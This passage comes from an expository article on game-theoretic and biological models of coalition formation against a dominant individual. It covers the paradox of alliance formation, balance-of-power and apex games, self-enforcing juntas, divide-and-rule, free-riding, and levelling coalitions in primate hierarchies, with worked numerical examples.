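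Multiplying out and subtracting shows that the first payoff is larger when

s(x − y) × [(s − 1)zb − c(x + y + z)] > 0

Since x is greater than y, only the part in square brackets matters, and dividing it by zb gives

s > 1 + k(x + y + z)/z

Z must also prefer helping Y to staying out, which this condition guarantees. The condition for Y to help Z against X is the same, except that the last division is by y rather than z.

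Because x is greater than y, the sum x + y + z is always more than 2y, so Y can prefer Z only if s is greater than 1 + 2k. Just above that value, Y helps Z only if X and Y are almost equally strong and Z is very weak, and Z would still side with X. The sum is also always more than 3z, so Z can prefer Y only if s is greater than 1 + 3k. Above that value Y and Z may prefer each other, but just above it they do so only if all three are almost equally strong. If losing has any cost, simply adding strengths (s = 1) is never enough to make either prefer the other.

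Rearranging Z's condition gives the greatest strength that X can have before Z abandons Y:

x < z((s − 1)/k − 1) − y

Y's own limit is never lower, because Y is at least as strong as Z and can expect a larger share whoever the partner is. So Z's limit decides whether each prefers the other. With y = z = 1 and s = 2, the strongest individual may be up to 8 times as strong as each of the others if k is 0.1, but only 3 times as strong if k is 0.2. More generally, for two equal weak individuals the threshold is

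R* = (s − 1)/k − 2

Doubling the cost of losing reduces this threshold by more than half. A stronger partner also reduces it. If Y's strength rises from 1 to 4 and k is 0.1, the threshold for x falls from 8 to 5. The coalition would be stronger, but Z might no longer join because it would receive only a fifth of the prize.

These are limits on whom the two weaker parties would choose to fight, which may differ from the limits on whom they could beat. With s = 2, two individuals of strength 1 have an even chance against an opponent of strength 4. When losing does little harm, however, they form coalitions that usually fail. If k is 0.1, for example, they will take on an opponent of strength 8 and lose two times out of three. Z joins Y in this fight because helping X would be no better for him. Helping Y gives him a one-in-three chance of half the prize, which is worth 0.1b after subtracting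 the expected harm from losing. Helping X gives him a 95% chance of a ninth of the prize, which is also worth 0.1b.

If k is 0.2, the weaker parties may instead fail to unite even when they would probably win. Against an opponent of strength 3.5, a coalition would have a 53% chance of winning and would be profitable. But Z expects 0.180b from helping the strongest and only 0.173b from resisting him, so he sides with the strongest.

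Even when Y and Z prefer each other as allies, they do not always side against X. If Y and Z fight each other, X joins Z, who would take a smaller share of the prize than Y. X's overall position depends on how much stronger he is. With strengths of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, s = 2 and k = 0.1, X does worst, with an expected 0.24 of the prize, compared with 0.30 for Y and 0.35 for Z. If X's strength rises to 2, he does best again, with 0.35, although the other two still unite against him whenever he fights either of them. Being only slightly stronger than the others is a disadvantage here because it leads them to unite against X without giving him much protection.

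Ihara relates this to the small canine teeth of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human line. If coalitions made the strongest males do worst in competition for mates, natural selection could have favoured weaker weapons and less aggression. Opponents would then be less dangerous, which would lower k and make further coalitions more likely. This explanation is possible but not established, and it requires allies who coordinate well enough for s to exceed 1 + 3k.

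### When the allies will fight each other next

Economists usually derive a division by strength differently. They assume that the winning pair cannot make a binding agreement to share the prize, so its two members fight over it. If each member's chance of winning this second fight is proportional to his strength, so is his expected share.

*Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) shows that when allies must fight each other after winning, a coalition has no advantage unless there is some kind of synergy. Suppose that three individuals with strengths of 3, 2 and 2 fight separately, and each wins with a probability equal to his share of the total strength. Each of the weaker two wins 2/7 of the time. If they ally, the pair wins 4/7 of the time, and each then has an even chance against the other, which again gives 2/7. The result is the same for any strengths and any choice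 of ally. The economist Kai Konrad called this the paradox of alliance formation, since real alliances are common.

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, showed that two of three parties ally if and only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that their combined strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together. The alliance then tends to form between the two weaker parties. It always does in the general ratio form when each side's strength is raised to a power μ greater than 1.

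The economists Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang independently reached essentially the same result. Bloch reports an example from their 1997 working paper in which the strengths are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and μ is 2. In a three-way fight, the strongest would win 55% of the time and the weakest 6%. If the two weaker parties ally, the strongest wins 42% of the time, the middle one 50% and the weakest 8%, so nearly all the benefit goes to the middle party. The weakest still does slightly better than he would by allying with the strongest, which would give him a 7% chance.

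The pattern is less regular under the logistic contest success function, which depends on differences in strength rather than ratios. Under the condition Skaperdas derived for this case, if the logistic function's μ is 1 and the three individuals have strengths of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, the two strongest unite against the weakest. If all three strengths triple, the two weakest unite against the strongest. The strength ratios are the same in both cases, so R alone does not determine which two will unite.

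Allies who expect to fight each other later may also prefer not to start a fight. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models a junta whose three members share the spoils of office in proportion to their power for as long as they keep the peace. Anyone who loses a fight loses everything. If μ is greater than 1, a victorious pair always fights, because the stronger member expects more from a fight than from his peaceful share.

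Suppose that the three have 40%, 32% and 28% of the power. If μ is 2, the weakest can expect 30% of the spoils by joining the middle member against the strongest. This is more than the 28% he has in peace, so he agrees. If μ is 8, the pair has a 96% chance of winning the first fight, but the weakest then has only a 26% chance of beating his partner. His overall chance is about 25%, so he refuses. When luck matters less, the pair is more likely to beat the strongest, but the coalition is less profitable for the weakest because his partner is also more likely to beat him afterward.

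The middle member can get around this refusal by attacking the strongest alone, which rules out peace. If the weakest stays out, he will probably have to face the strongest by himself, and his chance of surviving both rounds is about 8%. Joining the attack raises that chance to 25%, so he joins. Polborn and Polborn prove that this works whenever μ is large enough, provided that all three differ in strength and the weaker two together are stronger than the strongest. Once fighting has begun, the weakest may therefore join a coalition that he would never have agreed to in advance.

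All these models fix each party's strength beforehand. If the parties can choose how much effort to put in, each ally has a reason to leave the fighting to the other. He also has less to fight for, because winning only gives him the chance to fight again. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2003) found in *Olson vs. Coase* that under these conditions no two of three parties gain by allying.

Later work found several exceptions. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, assume that allies' efforts are complementary, meaning each ally's effort makes the other's more useful. Alliances form if the efforts are moderately complementary, but not if they are too substitutable or too complementary. Bloch describes another exception, from a model by Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which each party has a limited budget and the highest spender always wins. Two equal weak parties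 can gain by pooling their budgets if each has more than half as much as the strongest and the prize is large enough. The strongest party's expected profit then falls to zero.

Rivalry between allies may help them against their common enemy. Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* presents a model in which allies who distrust each other commit more resources and leave less of the work to their partners, which makes them more likely to win. The weaker ally has to commit a larger share of its resources than the stronger one does.

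### Why similar models disagree

The paradox of alliance formation helps to explain why small changes in these models have such large effects. In Ihara's Model 3, if s is 1 and losing costs nothing, Z's payoff is bz/(x + y + z) whomever he helps, so any further assumption may decide his choice. A cost of losing gives him a reason to help the stronger partner, who makes defeat less likely, while synergy gives him a reason to help the weaker one.

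Tan and Wang gave a general reason for the second effect in *Coalition formation in the presence of continuing conflict* (2010), which Ihara summarises. The weak unite if a weaker partner adds more fighting strength per unit of his own strength than a stronger one does. Suppose s is 2 and an individual of strength 1 is choosing an ally. A partner of strength 1 raises his side's strength from 1 to 4, a gain of 3 per unit. A partner of strength 4 raises it from 1 to 10, a gain of only 2.25 per unit. Since a partner's claim on the prize grows with his strength, the weaker partner adds more strength relative to his claim.

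An earlier model by Ihara (2020) also includes synergy and division by strength, but it predicts only revolutionary coalitions. In that model, one individual chooses whom to attack, and the third then helps either side or waits to fight the winner. Ihara gives two reasons why its predictions differ from those of the 2024 models. First, losing a fight carries no penalty in the 2020 model, so there is no reason to prefer a strong partner. Second, an attacker in the 2020 model can keep a potential ally by attacking someone else. In the 2024 models, a quarrel starts at random and the individual who receives help cannot refuse it, so Z may have X as an ally when he would rather have had Y.

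*A game-theoretic model of coalition formation among primates* (Stamatopoulos, Sengupta and colleagues, 2009) also assumes fully informed individuals who divide the prize by strength, but it allows any of the three types of coalition to form. Individuals propose alliances and accept or reject them until a pair agrees or everyone has refused. Allies' strengths add up, so no synergy favours the weaker partner, and the outcome depends on how the three strengths compare. Ihara doubts that animals could do the reasoning such a negotiation requires.

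The models also differ in what happens to someone who stays out of a fight. In Ihara's 2024 models he gets nothing, so even a small share of the strongest individual's winnings is attractive. In Polborn and Polborn's model he remains in the contest and faces the winner. Once two others are fighting, he never joins the stronger side, because he would be risking his life to ensure that he faces the more dangerous opponent next. He may still do badly by waiting. Polborn and Polborn mention the three men who shared power in Rome after Julius Caesar's death. When Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of them, in 36 BC, Mark Antony stayed out, and Octavian later defeated Antony too.

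## Games in which many players choose coalitions

Among three parties, the two weaker ones form the only coalition that can oppose the strongest. If six weak individuals face a strong one, 57 coalitions could oppose him, and he may try to recruit members from any of them. Political scientists and economists have therefore studied which of the coalitions that could win would form and last.

If strengths add and the side with the greater total always wins, no coalition can check an individual who has more than half of all the strength. An individual R times as strong as each of n others has R/(R + n) of the total, which is more than half when R is greater than n. This is the same threshold as in the linear law, but the one-half limit also applies when members have unequal strengths. Members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can together beat someone with a strength of 10, who has 45% of the total,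 but not someone with a strength of 13, who has 52%. Models of primate hierarchies contain a similar limit. The one-half limit depends on strengths adding. Under the square law, six equal members could check someone with up to 86% of all the strength, but in one-to-one fighting with protective skill, they would lose to someone with 30%.

### The balance of power

In the 1980s, the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook used the one-half threshold to study how countries stay independent when no higher authority protects them. In their model, which Bloch describes, any coalition with more than half of all resources can take the resources of the rest. Countries compete for resources, which also determine their strength, so a country that gains too much can absorb its former partners. Governments foresee this and refuse any gain that would put their own survival at risk.

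Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a world *system-stable* if no country risks losing its sovereignty, and *resource-stable* if the distribution of resources changes only because some economies grow faster than others. Niou and Ordeshook proved that resource stability requires one country to own exactly half of all resources. Suppose three countries have 40, 35 and 25 units. Any two of them can rob the third, so no country's holdings are secure. If the largest has 50, the other two together cannot outweigh it. Neither of them will help it get more, because with 51 units it could take everything.

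A threatened country can use this to save itself. If countries with 40 and 35 units are about to divide up a third with 25, the third can give 10 units to the largest and keep 15. The largest then has exactly half of all units, and the others would not let it gain more. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, replies that this works only if the other attacker has no time to respond. Otherwise that attacker would side with the victim, and their combined 60 units would be enough to stop the transfer.

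Wagner's own model allows no binding agreements. In it, systems of two to five countries can be stable, and in one sense three is the most stable number. Wagner also found that countries may be less secure if they can make binding agreements. The countries with 40 and 35 units could agree to take 10 and 15 units from the third. This would eliminate the third country and leave the other two with 50 each, so neither could threaten the other. Without a binding agreement, each has to worry that the other will seize its part faster and pass the halfway mark, so both have a reason to let the third country survive.

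System stability is easier to achieve. Niou and Ordeshook showed that a country can survive if it is *essential*, meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. A country with 5 units out of 100 is not essential if the others have 40, 30 and 25, because any two of the larger countries can win without it. If the others have 48, 27 and 20, the same country is essential, because the largest can win with its help and the other two need it to beat the largest. The weakest country is therefore safer in the second case, even though the largest country has more units than in the first.

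### One large player and many small ones

The distribution of 48, 27, 20 and 5 is an example of an *apex game*, in which the large player wins with any single ally and the small players win only if they all unite. Another example is the earlier case of one individual of strength 5 and six of strength 1. With n equal small players, the game takes this form whenever R is between n − 2 and n. If a coalition can only just check a strong individual, he can therefore break it by recruiting a single member.

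The *core* is the most demanding of several methods game theorists use to predict how players would divide a prize. It contains every division that no coalition could improve on for all its members. An apex game has no such division. If the six small players share the prize equally, the large player can offer one of them a quarter of it. If that player accepts, each of the other five can offer to take the same place for less. In *Coalitions*, Humphreys (2008) describes the same difficulty when three people divide a dollar by majority vote, since two of them can always find another agreement that both prefer.

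A player's *Shapley value* is the probability that he turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the players join in random order. In the game with six small players, the large player does this unless he joins first or last, so his value is 5/7 (about 71%). Each small player's value is 1/21 (about 5%). The large player's value is therefore 15 times that of a small player, although he is only five times as strong.

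The *nucleolus* is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. A coalition's complaint is what it could win minus what its members receive. The nucleolus gives the large player 5/11 and each small player 1/11, in proportion to their strengths. The large player and any one ally together receive 6/11, as do the six small players, so these coalitions have equal complaints.

The *bargaining set* is based on the threats that players can make after a coalition has formed. Suppose that the large player has recruited one ally and wants to keep 90% of the prize. The ally could join the other five instead, keep 11% for himself and offer each of them almost 18%. To win over one of the five, the large player would have to match that offer, which would leave him with only 82%, so his demand for 90% is too high. He can answer such threats only if he keeps no more than 5/6 (about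 83%). A similar argument shows that his ally cannot demand more than half. The bargaining set therefore gives the large player between 50% and 83% and his ally the rest, while the other five get nothing.

These predictions differ partly because the Shapley value and the nucleolus assess each player's position before any coalition has formed, while the bargaining set describes a deal between particular partners. Experimenters have had people play apex games in the laboratory to see which prediction comes closest to what they do.

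All these solutions assume that partners will keep their agreements. Humphreys even defines a coalition as a group whose members have an agreement that an outsider enforces. Six people who overthrow a strong man usually have no one to enforce their agreement about what happens next.

### Coalitions that have to enforce themselves

*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, drops the assumption of outside enforcement. In Polborn and Polborn's summary, the model concerns a junta whose members share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. The winners may then split again, and nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on a partner. Each member foresees this and refuses to join a coalition that would later remove him.

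One can determine whether a coalition is self-enforcing by starting with the smallest groups and working upward. A single individual is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to remove. Two people are not, unless they are equally powerful, because the stronger can remove the weaker. A larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group within it has more than half of its power.

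Consider four people with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker ones have a combined strength of 12, so they can remove the strongest. Afterward, none of them is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker will not take part. The coalition of three is therefore stable. Nobody will side with the strongest person instead, because he is stronger than any two of the others combined and could remove his partners afterward.

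If there are only three people, with strengths of 3, 4 and 6, the two weaker ones could together defeat the strongest by 7 to 6. But the second strongest would then remove the weakest, so the weakest refuses to join and all three remain. The strongest keeps his place because the other two do not trust each other. They still restrain him, since he cannot beat both and neither will help him remove the other.

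| Strengths | Can the others beat the strongest? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | Yes, 12 to 10 | The three weaker remove the 10 and hold together |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | No, 12 to 13 | The 13 removes everyone else |
| 3, 4, 6 | Yes, 7 to 6 | All three remain |
| 4, 4, 6 | Yes, 8 to 6 | The two weaker remove the 6 and hold together |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | Yes, 21 to 20 | All four remain |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | Yes, 15 to 10 | The 3, 8 and 10 remove the 4 |

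In the first two rows, increasing the strongest individual's strength from 10 to 13 takes him from certain removal to complete control. In the fifth row, an example from Polborn and Polborn, the three weaker people could defeat the strongest, but the one with strength 11 would then remove those with strengths 3 and 7.

A stronger ally can also make a coalition useless. If the person with strength 5 in the first row has strength 8 instead, the three weaker people have a total strength of 15 rather than 12. But the two weakest will not join him against the person with strength 10, because he could then remove them both. Instead, the two strongest people accept the person with strength 3 as a partner, and the three of them remove the person with strength 4. None of the three who remain outweighs the other two. The two strongest prefer the weaker partner because the spoils are shared in proportion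 to power, so each of them gets a larger share.

Whether a coalition holds together also depends on its size. Suppose its members are almost but not exactly equal in power. Two will not hold together, but three will, because any two who removed the third would be left as an unstable pair. Groups of four, five or six will not hold together, because three of their members always have more than half of the power and would hold together without the rest. Seven will, because any three of them have less than half of the power and any larger group that could remove the others would itself break up. The next stable size is 15. If the six weak individuals in the earlier example are slightly unequal, three of them can expect the others to drive them out after the victory, and they may refuse to join. A seventh member would solve the problem but would also reduce everyone's share.

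A pair of equally strong members is self-enforcing, as in the fourth row, because neither can remove the other. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which people can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. In a group with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the member with strength 4 could give up one unit to match the weakest member. Neither of the two could then remove the other, and together they could remove the strongest member by 6 to 5.

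Losses from fighting can have a similar effect. Polborn and Polborn point out that they may protect a surviving pair from a further fight and so make the original coalition more attractive. In the group with strengths of 3, 4 and 6, suppose that each fight destroys 45% of what the winners can share. Once the 6 is gone, the 4 would have 57% of the remaining benefits in peace but only 55% if he removed the 3, so he leaves the 3 alone. The 3 ends up with about 23.6% of the original benefits, slightly more than the 23.1% he had before, so he agrees to join. The coalition forms only if each fight destroys between 43% and 46%. Below that range, the 4 would gain by removing the 3, and above it, the 3 would end up with less than he had before.

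All these results rely on perfect foresight. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, power changes hands at most once, because anyone who would be removed at a second step refuses to help with the first. Polborn and Polborn contrast this with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev. He drove Trotsky out of the country in 1929 and removed his remaining partners from the leadership in 1929 and 1930. Polborn and Polborn think it more likely that these capable politicians thought the risk worth taking than that they failed to foresee it. They add chance to the model, and a lasting division of power among three people then becomes rare.

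The peace among 3, 4 and 6 also requires that nobody can start a fight alone. Otherwise the 4 could draw the 3 into a fight by attacking the 6, as the middle member does in Polborn and Polborn's model.

### When wealth is also power

In the junta model, a person's power stays the same when he removes a rival. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studies games in which power changes with wealth. Any coalition can take wealth from a less powerful one at no cost and with certainty, and the wealth it takes can make it more powerful.

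In the simplest case, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. Suppose one person has 50% of all wealth and two others have 25% each. If the richest robbed one of the two while the other stood aside, he would have 75% and could then rob the other as well. The other therefore defends the victim, and since their combined wealth equals the rich man's, he cannot take anything. If he had 51%, he could take everything. As in Niou and Ordeshook's model, the others can check the strongest party if it has half of the total, but not if it has more.

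Numbers can count as well as wealth. Suppose that each person contributes a fixed amount of power, u, in addition to his wealth, and that total wealth is 1. A rich person with wealth w can overcome n others if

w + u > (1 − w) + nu

which means that

w > 1/2 + (n − 1)u/2

If six others oppose him and u is 0.1, he needs more than 75% of all wealth. If u is 0.2, he cannot overcome them even if he owns everything.

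Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2019), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, let people differ in how much power they contribute apart from their wealth. This matters if the strong individual has an advantage that others cannot take from him, such as skill. If he contributes 0.4 and each of the six contributes 0.1, he needs only 60% of the wealth to overcome them.

Jordan looks for *stable sets*, which are groups of distributions that can last. No coalition can move directly from one distribution in the set to another, and from any distribution outside the set, some coalition can move to one inside it. Every stable set in Jordan's games is finite, but a game can have more than one. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) constructs games in which powerful players can overcome everyone else except in a few special distributions. A game of this kind with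 13 players can have as many as 16 stable sets, so two groups with the same rules of power may settle into different patterns of ownership.

The weak are often safe in these games only because bystanders step in. *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, by Jordan and Obadia, studies a version in which the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. But the robbers need to outnumber only the people directly affected, so two people can rob a third while four others look on. The four might prevent the robbery if they expected to be next, but each might also hope that the others would deal with it.

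### Leaving the effort to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people often fail to act in their common interest because each can enjoy the result without contributing to it, which is called *free-riding*. In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and of Jordan, winning requires no effort from a coalition's members, so free-riding does not arise.

Effort can be added to the ratio form of the contest success function. Let E be the coalition's total effort and F the strong individual's, so that the coalition wins with probability E/(E + F). Each member gains v if it wins, and the strong individual gains V if it loses. If each unit of effort costs 1, a member adds effort until one more unit would bring a benefit of exactly 1:

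v × F/(E + F)² = 1

The strong individual does the same:

V × E/(E + F)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives E/F = v/V, which does not depend on the number of members. Suppose a bully gains 30 from dominating six people, and each of them would gain 5 from being free of him. Both sides have 30 at stake, so the six would have an even chance if they acted as one person. If each decides for himself, they behave like a single person with 5 at stake and win only one time in seven. Adding eighteen members would not help, because the original six would reduce their efforts by as much as the new members contributed.

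The result changes if effort becomes more costly the more of it a person makes, as when people tire. If the cost of an effort e is e²/2, the same calculation gives

E/F = √(nv/V)

A large group then has an advantage because it can divide the work among more members. The table shows the coalition's chance of winning when the strong individual has 30 at stake. In one column, each member gains 5 from victory whatever the coalition's size, and in the other, the members split 30 equally.

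| Cost of extra effort | Members | Each gains 5 | They divide 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 14% | 14% |
| Constant | 24 | 14% | 4% |
| Rising | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Rising | 24 | 67% | 50% |

Olson expected small groups to be more effective than large ones, and economists came to accept this for prizes that the winners have to divide. According to Bloch, Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that small groups are not always more effective even for these prizes. In the table, they are more effective for a divided prize only when the cost of effort is constant. When the prize is freedom from a bully, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones.

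Members with more at stake tend to do more of the work. If each added unit of effort is as hard as the last, and one member would gain 6 while the others would gain 5, only the member who would gain 6 makes any effort. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a milder version of this in military alliances such as NATO, where the largest members bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

A coalition can reduce free-riding if those who take part gain something the others do not. Bloch describes work by Shmuel Nitzan on groups that divide part of their winnings equally and the rest according to effort. Members work harder when more of the prize depends on effort. In later models, two groups of equal size both choose to reward effort, though both would be better off sharing equally, because their extra efforts cancel out. A coalition facing a single strong individual has less reason to worry that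 its extra effort will be cancelled out, since the individual has no free-riding problem and already makes his full effort.

### Knowing that the others will come

People who are willing to fight may still stay at home if they doubt that the others will turn up. Suppose that all six weak individuals must turn up to win, that losing is half as bad as winning is good, and that staying at home brings neither gain nor loss. A member should turn up if the chance that all five others will is more than one in three. If each decides independently, he must believe that each of the others is more than 80% likely to turn up. If each is only 75% likely to turn up, the chance that all five will is 24%, and he should stay at home.

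Two extra members would help a great deal. If six of eight must turn up and each of the others is 75% likely to come, a member who joins wins 76% of the time. If he stays out, the others win 44% of the time. He gains more by joining, so the extra safety outweighs the temptation to free-ride.

A shared signal can achieve the same result without more members. If everyone has agreed to act when a certain event occurs, such as an attack on one of them, each member only has to judge whether the others saw the event and will keep to the plan, instead of making five separate guesses. He should join if there is a 75% chance that all the others will.

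Formal alliances can also reduce doubt about whether an ally will fight. In a model by James Morrow that Bloch describes, a country takes on the burden of maintaining an alliance only if war would harm it little enough that it would keep its promise. A potential attacker can therefore infer from the alliance that the ally is likely to fight. In Alastair Smith's models, a country loses honour if it breaks its promise, which makes it more willing to fight. From the historical record, Alan Sabrosky calculated in 1980 that allies honoured their commitments only 27% of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues later took account of the exact conditions in each treaty and put the figure at about 75%.

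### Divide and rule

A strong individual may also try to keep a coalition from forming. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled this in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004) to explain how rulers who plunder almost everyone can stay in power. In their model, a ruler taxes two groups that could remove him if both refused to support him. One group has to propose this first, and the ruler can then punish that group and use the proceeds to bribe the other.

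Suppose that each group produces 10 units a year and the ruler takes 4 from each. If the first group calls for a revolt, he can take all 10 of its units, give them to the second group and exempt that group from tax for the year. The second group then has 20 units this year, compared with 10 if it joins a successful revolt, but it will pay 4 units in every later year. The extra 10 units equal two and a half years of tax, so the second group accepts unless it cares about a longer period than that. The first group foresees this and never calls for a revolt, so the ruler collects his taxes every year without paying a bribe. Income from mines or foreign aid strengthens his position. With 12 more units to spend, he could offer a bribe worth five and a half years of tax.

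The cost of breaking a larger coalition depends on how many members the strong individual has to win over. Each member who changes sides weakens the coalition and strengthens him, so if he has a strength of 5 and each of the n members has a strength of 1, he needs just over (n − 5)/2 of them. Suppose he holds 30 units and has to pay each defector at least what they would gain from the coalition's victory. If the members want to divide his 30 units equally, he can break a coalition of six by paying one member 5 units. Breaking a coalition of 12 would cost him 10 units, and breaking one of 24 would cost 12.5. The total never exceeds half of what he has, because each member's share shrinks as the coalition grows. If the members instead want to be free of him, and this is worth 5 units to each, the cost is 20 units for 12 members and 50 for 24. He cannot afford to break a coalition of more than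 16.

Members can also protect themselves by acting at the same time. The ruler's strategy works only if he knows who moved first and can reach the others before they commit. If both groups act on a signal that everyone has seen, he has no single group to punish and has to bribe one of them in advance. A free press can provide such a signal, because it tells citizens what has happened and that others know it too. This may help explain why dictators restrict the media even though doing so makes their own bureaucracy less efficient. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) discusses this pattern.

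Small groups can plan in secret and more easily notice a wavering member, but they may be too weak to win and are easy to split. A strong party that is good at persuasion may not need to bribe or punish anyone. In the case where all six members have to turn up, it would only need to lower each member's confidence in each of the others from 85% to 75%.

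## Levelling coalitions in primate hierarchies

Males in a group of monkeys or apes compete for a fixed number of fertilizations, since only a certain number of females become fertile in a season. Each infant has one father, so one male's gain is another's loss. Pandit and van Schaik based their model of levelling coalitions on this competition. The model gives the conditions under which lower-ranking males are strong enough to take fertilizations from the top male, and identifies which of them would gain by doing so.

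The model's main quantity is the contest potential, β, which measures how steeply rewards fall with rank. The top male guards as many fertile females as he can, the next male guards as many of the rest as he can, and so on. If females become fertile one at a time, the top male can guard each in turn, and β is close to 1. If many are fertile at once, as in a large group with a short breeding season, he has to leave most of them to other males, and β is close to 0.

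### Which coalitions can beat the top male

Suppose that each male's expected share of the fertilizations is smaller by a fraction β than that of the male just above him. If the top male's share is x₁, the male of rank i receives

xᵢ = x₁(1 − β)^(i−1)

The shares of all N males add up to 1, which gives

x₁ = β / (1 − (1 − β)^N)

With 11 males and β = 0.3, the top male fathers 30.6% of the young, the second 21.4% and the lowest 0.9%.

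Pandit and van Schaik use a male's share as the measure of his strength, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' shares. For n males of neighbouring ranks, the lowest of whom has rank p, the sum is

x₁ × ((1 − β)^(p−n) − (1 − β)^p) / β

They can beat the top male if this is greater than x₁, which means that

(1 − β)^(p−n) − (1 − β)^p > β

If β = 0.3 and the coalition includes the lowest of the 11 males, (1 − β)^p is about 0.02, so 0.7^(11−n) must exceed 0.32. Since 0.7³ is 0.343 and 0.7⁴ is 0.240, the coalition needs at least eight members, ranked 4 to 11. A coalition whose lowest member is ranked 7 needs only five, ranked 3 to 7, because its members have larger shares. The condition does not depend on group size, so adding forty males at the bottom of the hierarchy would not change either answer.

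The largest possible coalition contains everyone below the top male. For this coalition the condition becomes

(1 − β) − (1 − β)^N > β

The subtracted term is always positive, so the condition fails whenever β is one half or more. This is the earlier one-half limit applied to shares of fertilizations. The actual limit is almost exactly one half with 11 males but only 0.38 with three.

The limit therefore depends on assuming that strength equals reward and that individual strengths add. With a synergy coefficient of s, the limit for a large group becomes s/(1 + s), which is two thirds when s is 2. Rewards may also exaggerate differences in strength. A male who is only slightly stronger than each of his rivals may win most fights with them and father most of the young, yet any two of them could beat him. When β is above one half, the top male gets most of the reward, but he may have much less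 than half of the group's total strength.

Pandit and van Schaik later dropped their argument that motivation matters more than fighting ability. In *Toward a general model for male-male coalitions in primate groups* (2006), van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel point out that a target with a lot to lose is motivated too, so the two sides' motivations may cancel out. They kept reward as the measure mainly because paternity tests can estimate it, whereas fighting ability is very hard to measure.

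### Which coalitions would benefit their members

The calculation so far tests only whether the coalition is strong enough. Every member must also gain, and the coalition of the five males ranked 3 to 7 fails this second test. Pandit and van Schaik represent levelling by multiplying β by a factor α between 0 and 1, which flattens the whole curve of rewards. A coalition is viable only if its highest-ranking member would gain from some flattening, in which case everyone ranked below him would gain too.

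In the group of 11 with β = 0.3, the third-ranked male loses from any levelling. The fourth-ranked male gains a little, and does best when the effective value of β falls to about 0.2. The table shows each male's share of the fertilizations before and after levelling to that value.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
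| 5 | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 2.4% |

A viable coalition can therefore include only males ranked 4 or lower. The smallest one that is strong enough has six members, ranked 4 to 9, whose combined strength exceeds the top male's by about 1%. He is 5.9 times as strong as their average member, just under the linear law's threshold of 6 for a coalition of this size. Any successful coalition needs the fourth-ranked male, because the seven males below him are too weak without him. However, he gains less than one percentage point, while the top male loses nine.

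In the table, males ranked 10 and 11 gain even if they stay out of the coalition of six, and males ranked 2 and 3 lose even though nobody attacks them. Both effects arise because the model flattens the whole curve, not because of anything a monkey would experience. Pandit and van Schaik accept that the gain to males outside the coalition is a real discrepancy, but flattening the curve lets them study one parameter instead of a separate change for every male.

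### Costs of injury and coordination

Pandit and van Schaik subtract a fixed amount from each coalition member's reward for the time and energy spent fighting. They also include a risk of injury, which is highest for the lowest-ranking members and shrinks as the coalition grows. In a coalition of six, the highest-ranking member faces a sixth of the lowest-ranking member's risk. Including this risk makes larger coalitions more attractive and discourages the weakest males from joining.

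The need to coordinate, by contrast, limits coalition size. Each member has to be ready to act with every other at the right time and place, so the loss from coordinating rises with the number of pairs. Two males form one pair, six form 15 and eight form 28. Pandit and van Schaik tried a loss to each member of 0.004 per pair, where 1 is the value of all the fertilizations. Each member of the coalition of six would then lose the equivalent of 6% of the fertilizations, far more than the fourth-ranked male could gain.

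Small coalitions can still form despite this cost if β is low, but their members come from lower ranks. With β = 0.1 in the same group, the males ranked 5 and 6 can beat the top male, but the fifth gains almost nothing from levelling, so even a small cost keeps him from joining. The males ranked 7 and 8 are also just strong enough to win, and each could gain more than one percentage point, which exceeds the coordination cost of 0.4 points.

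Pandit and van Schaik apply these results to human foragers, whose levelling coalitions are much larger than those of baboons. They suggest that pair-bonding keeps β low among foragers, because few men have several wives. Large coalitions would then be viable without hunting weapons, political intelligence or moral communities, which Boehm had considered essential. They add that language may make coordination easier and that the risk of injury may favour larger coalitions.

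This argument shows that low β could be enough in principle, but it does not rule out a role for the human abilities it sets aside. Coordinating easily through language is itself a special human ability, and coalitions may partly explain why rewards among foragers are so equal. In later work with Gintis and Boehm (2019), van Schaik gave weapons a larger role and also stressed the advantage of individuals who could communicate and persuade.

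### Taking the top male's place

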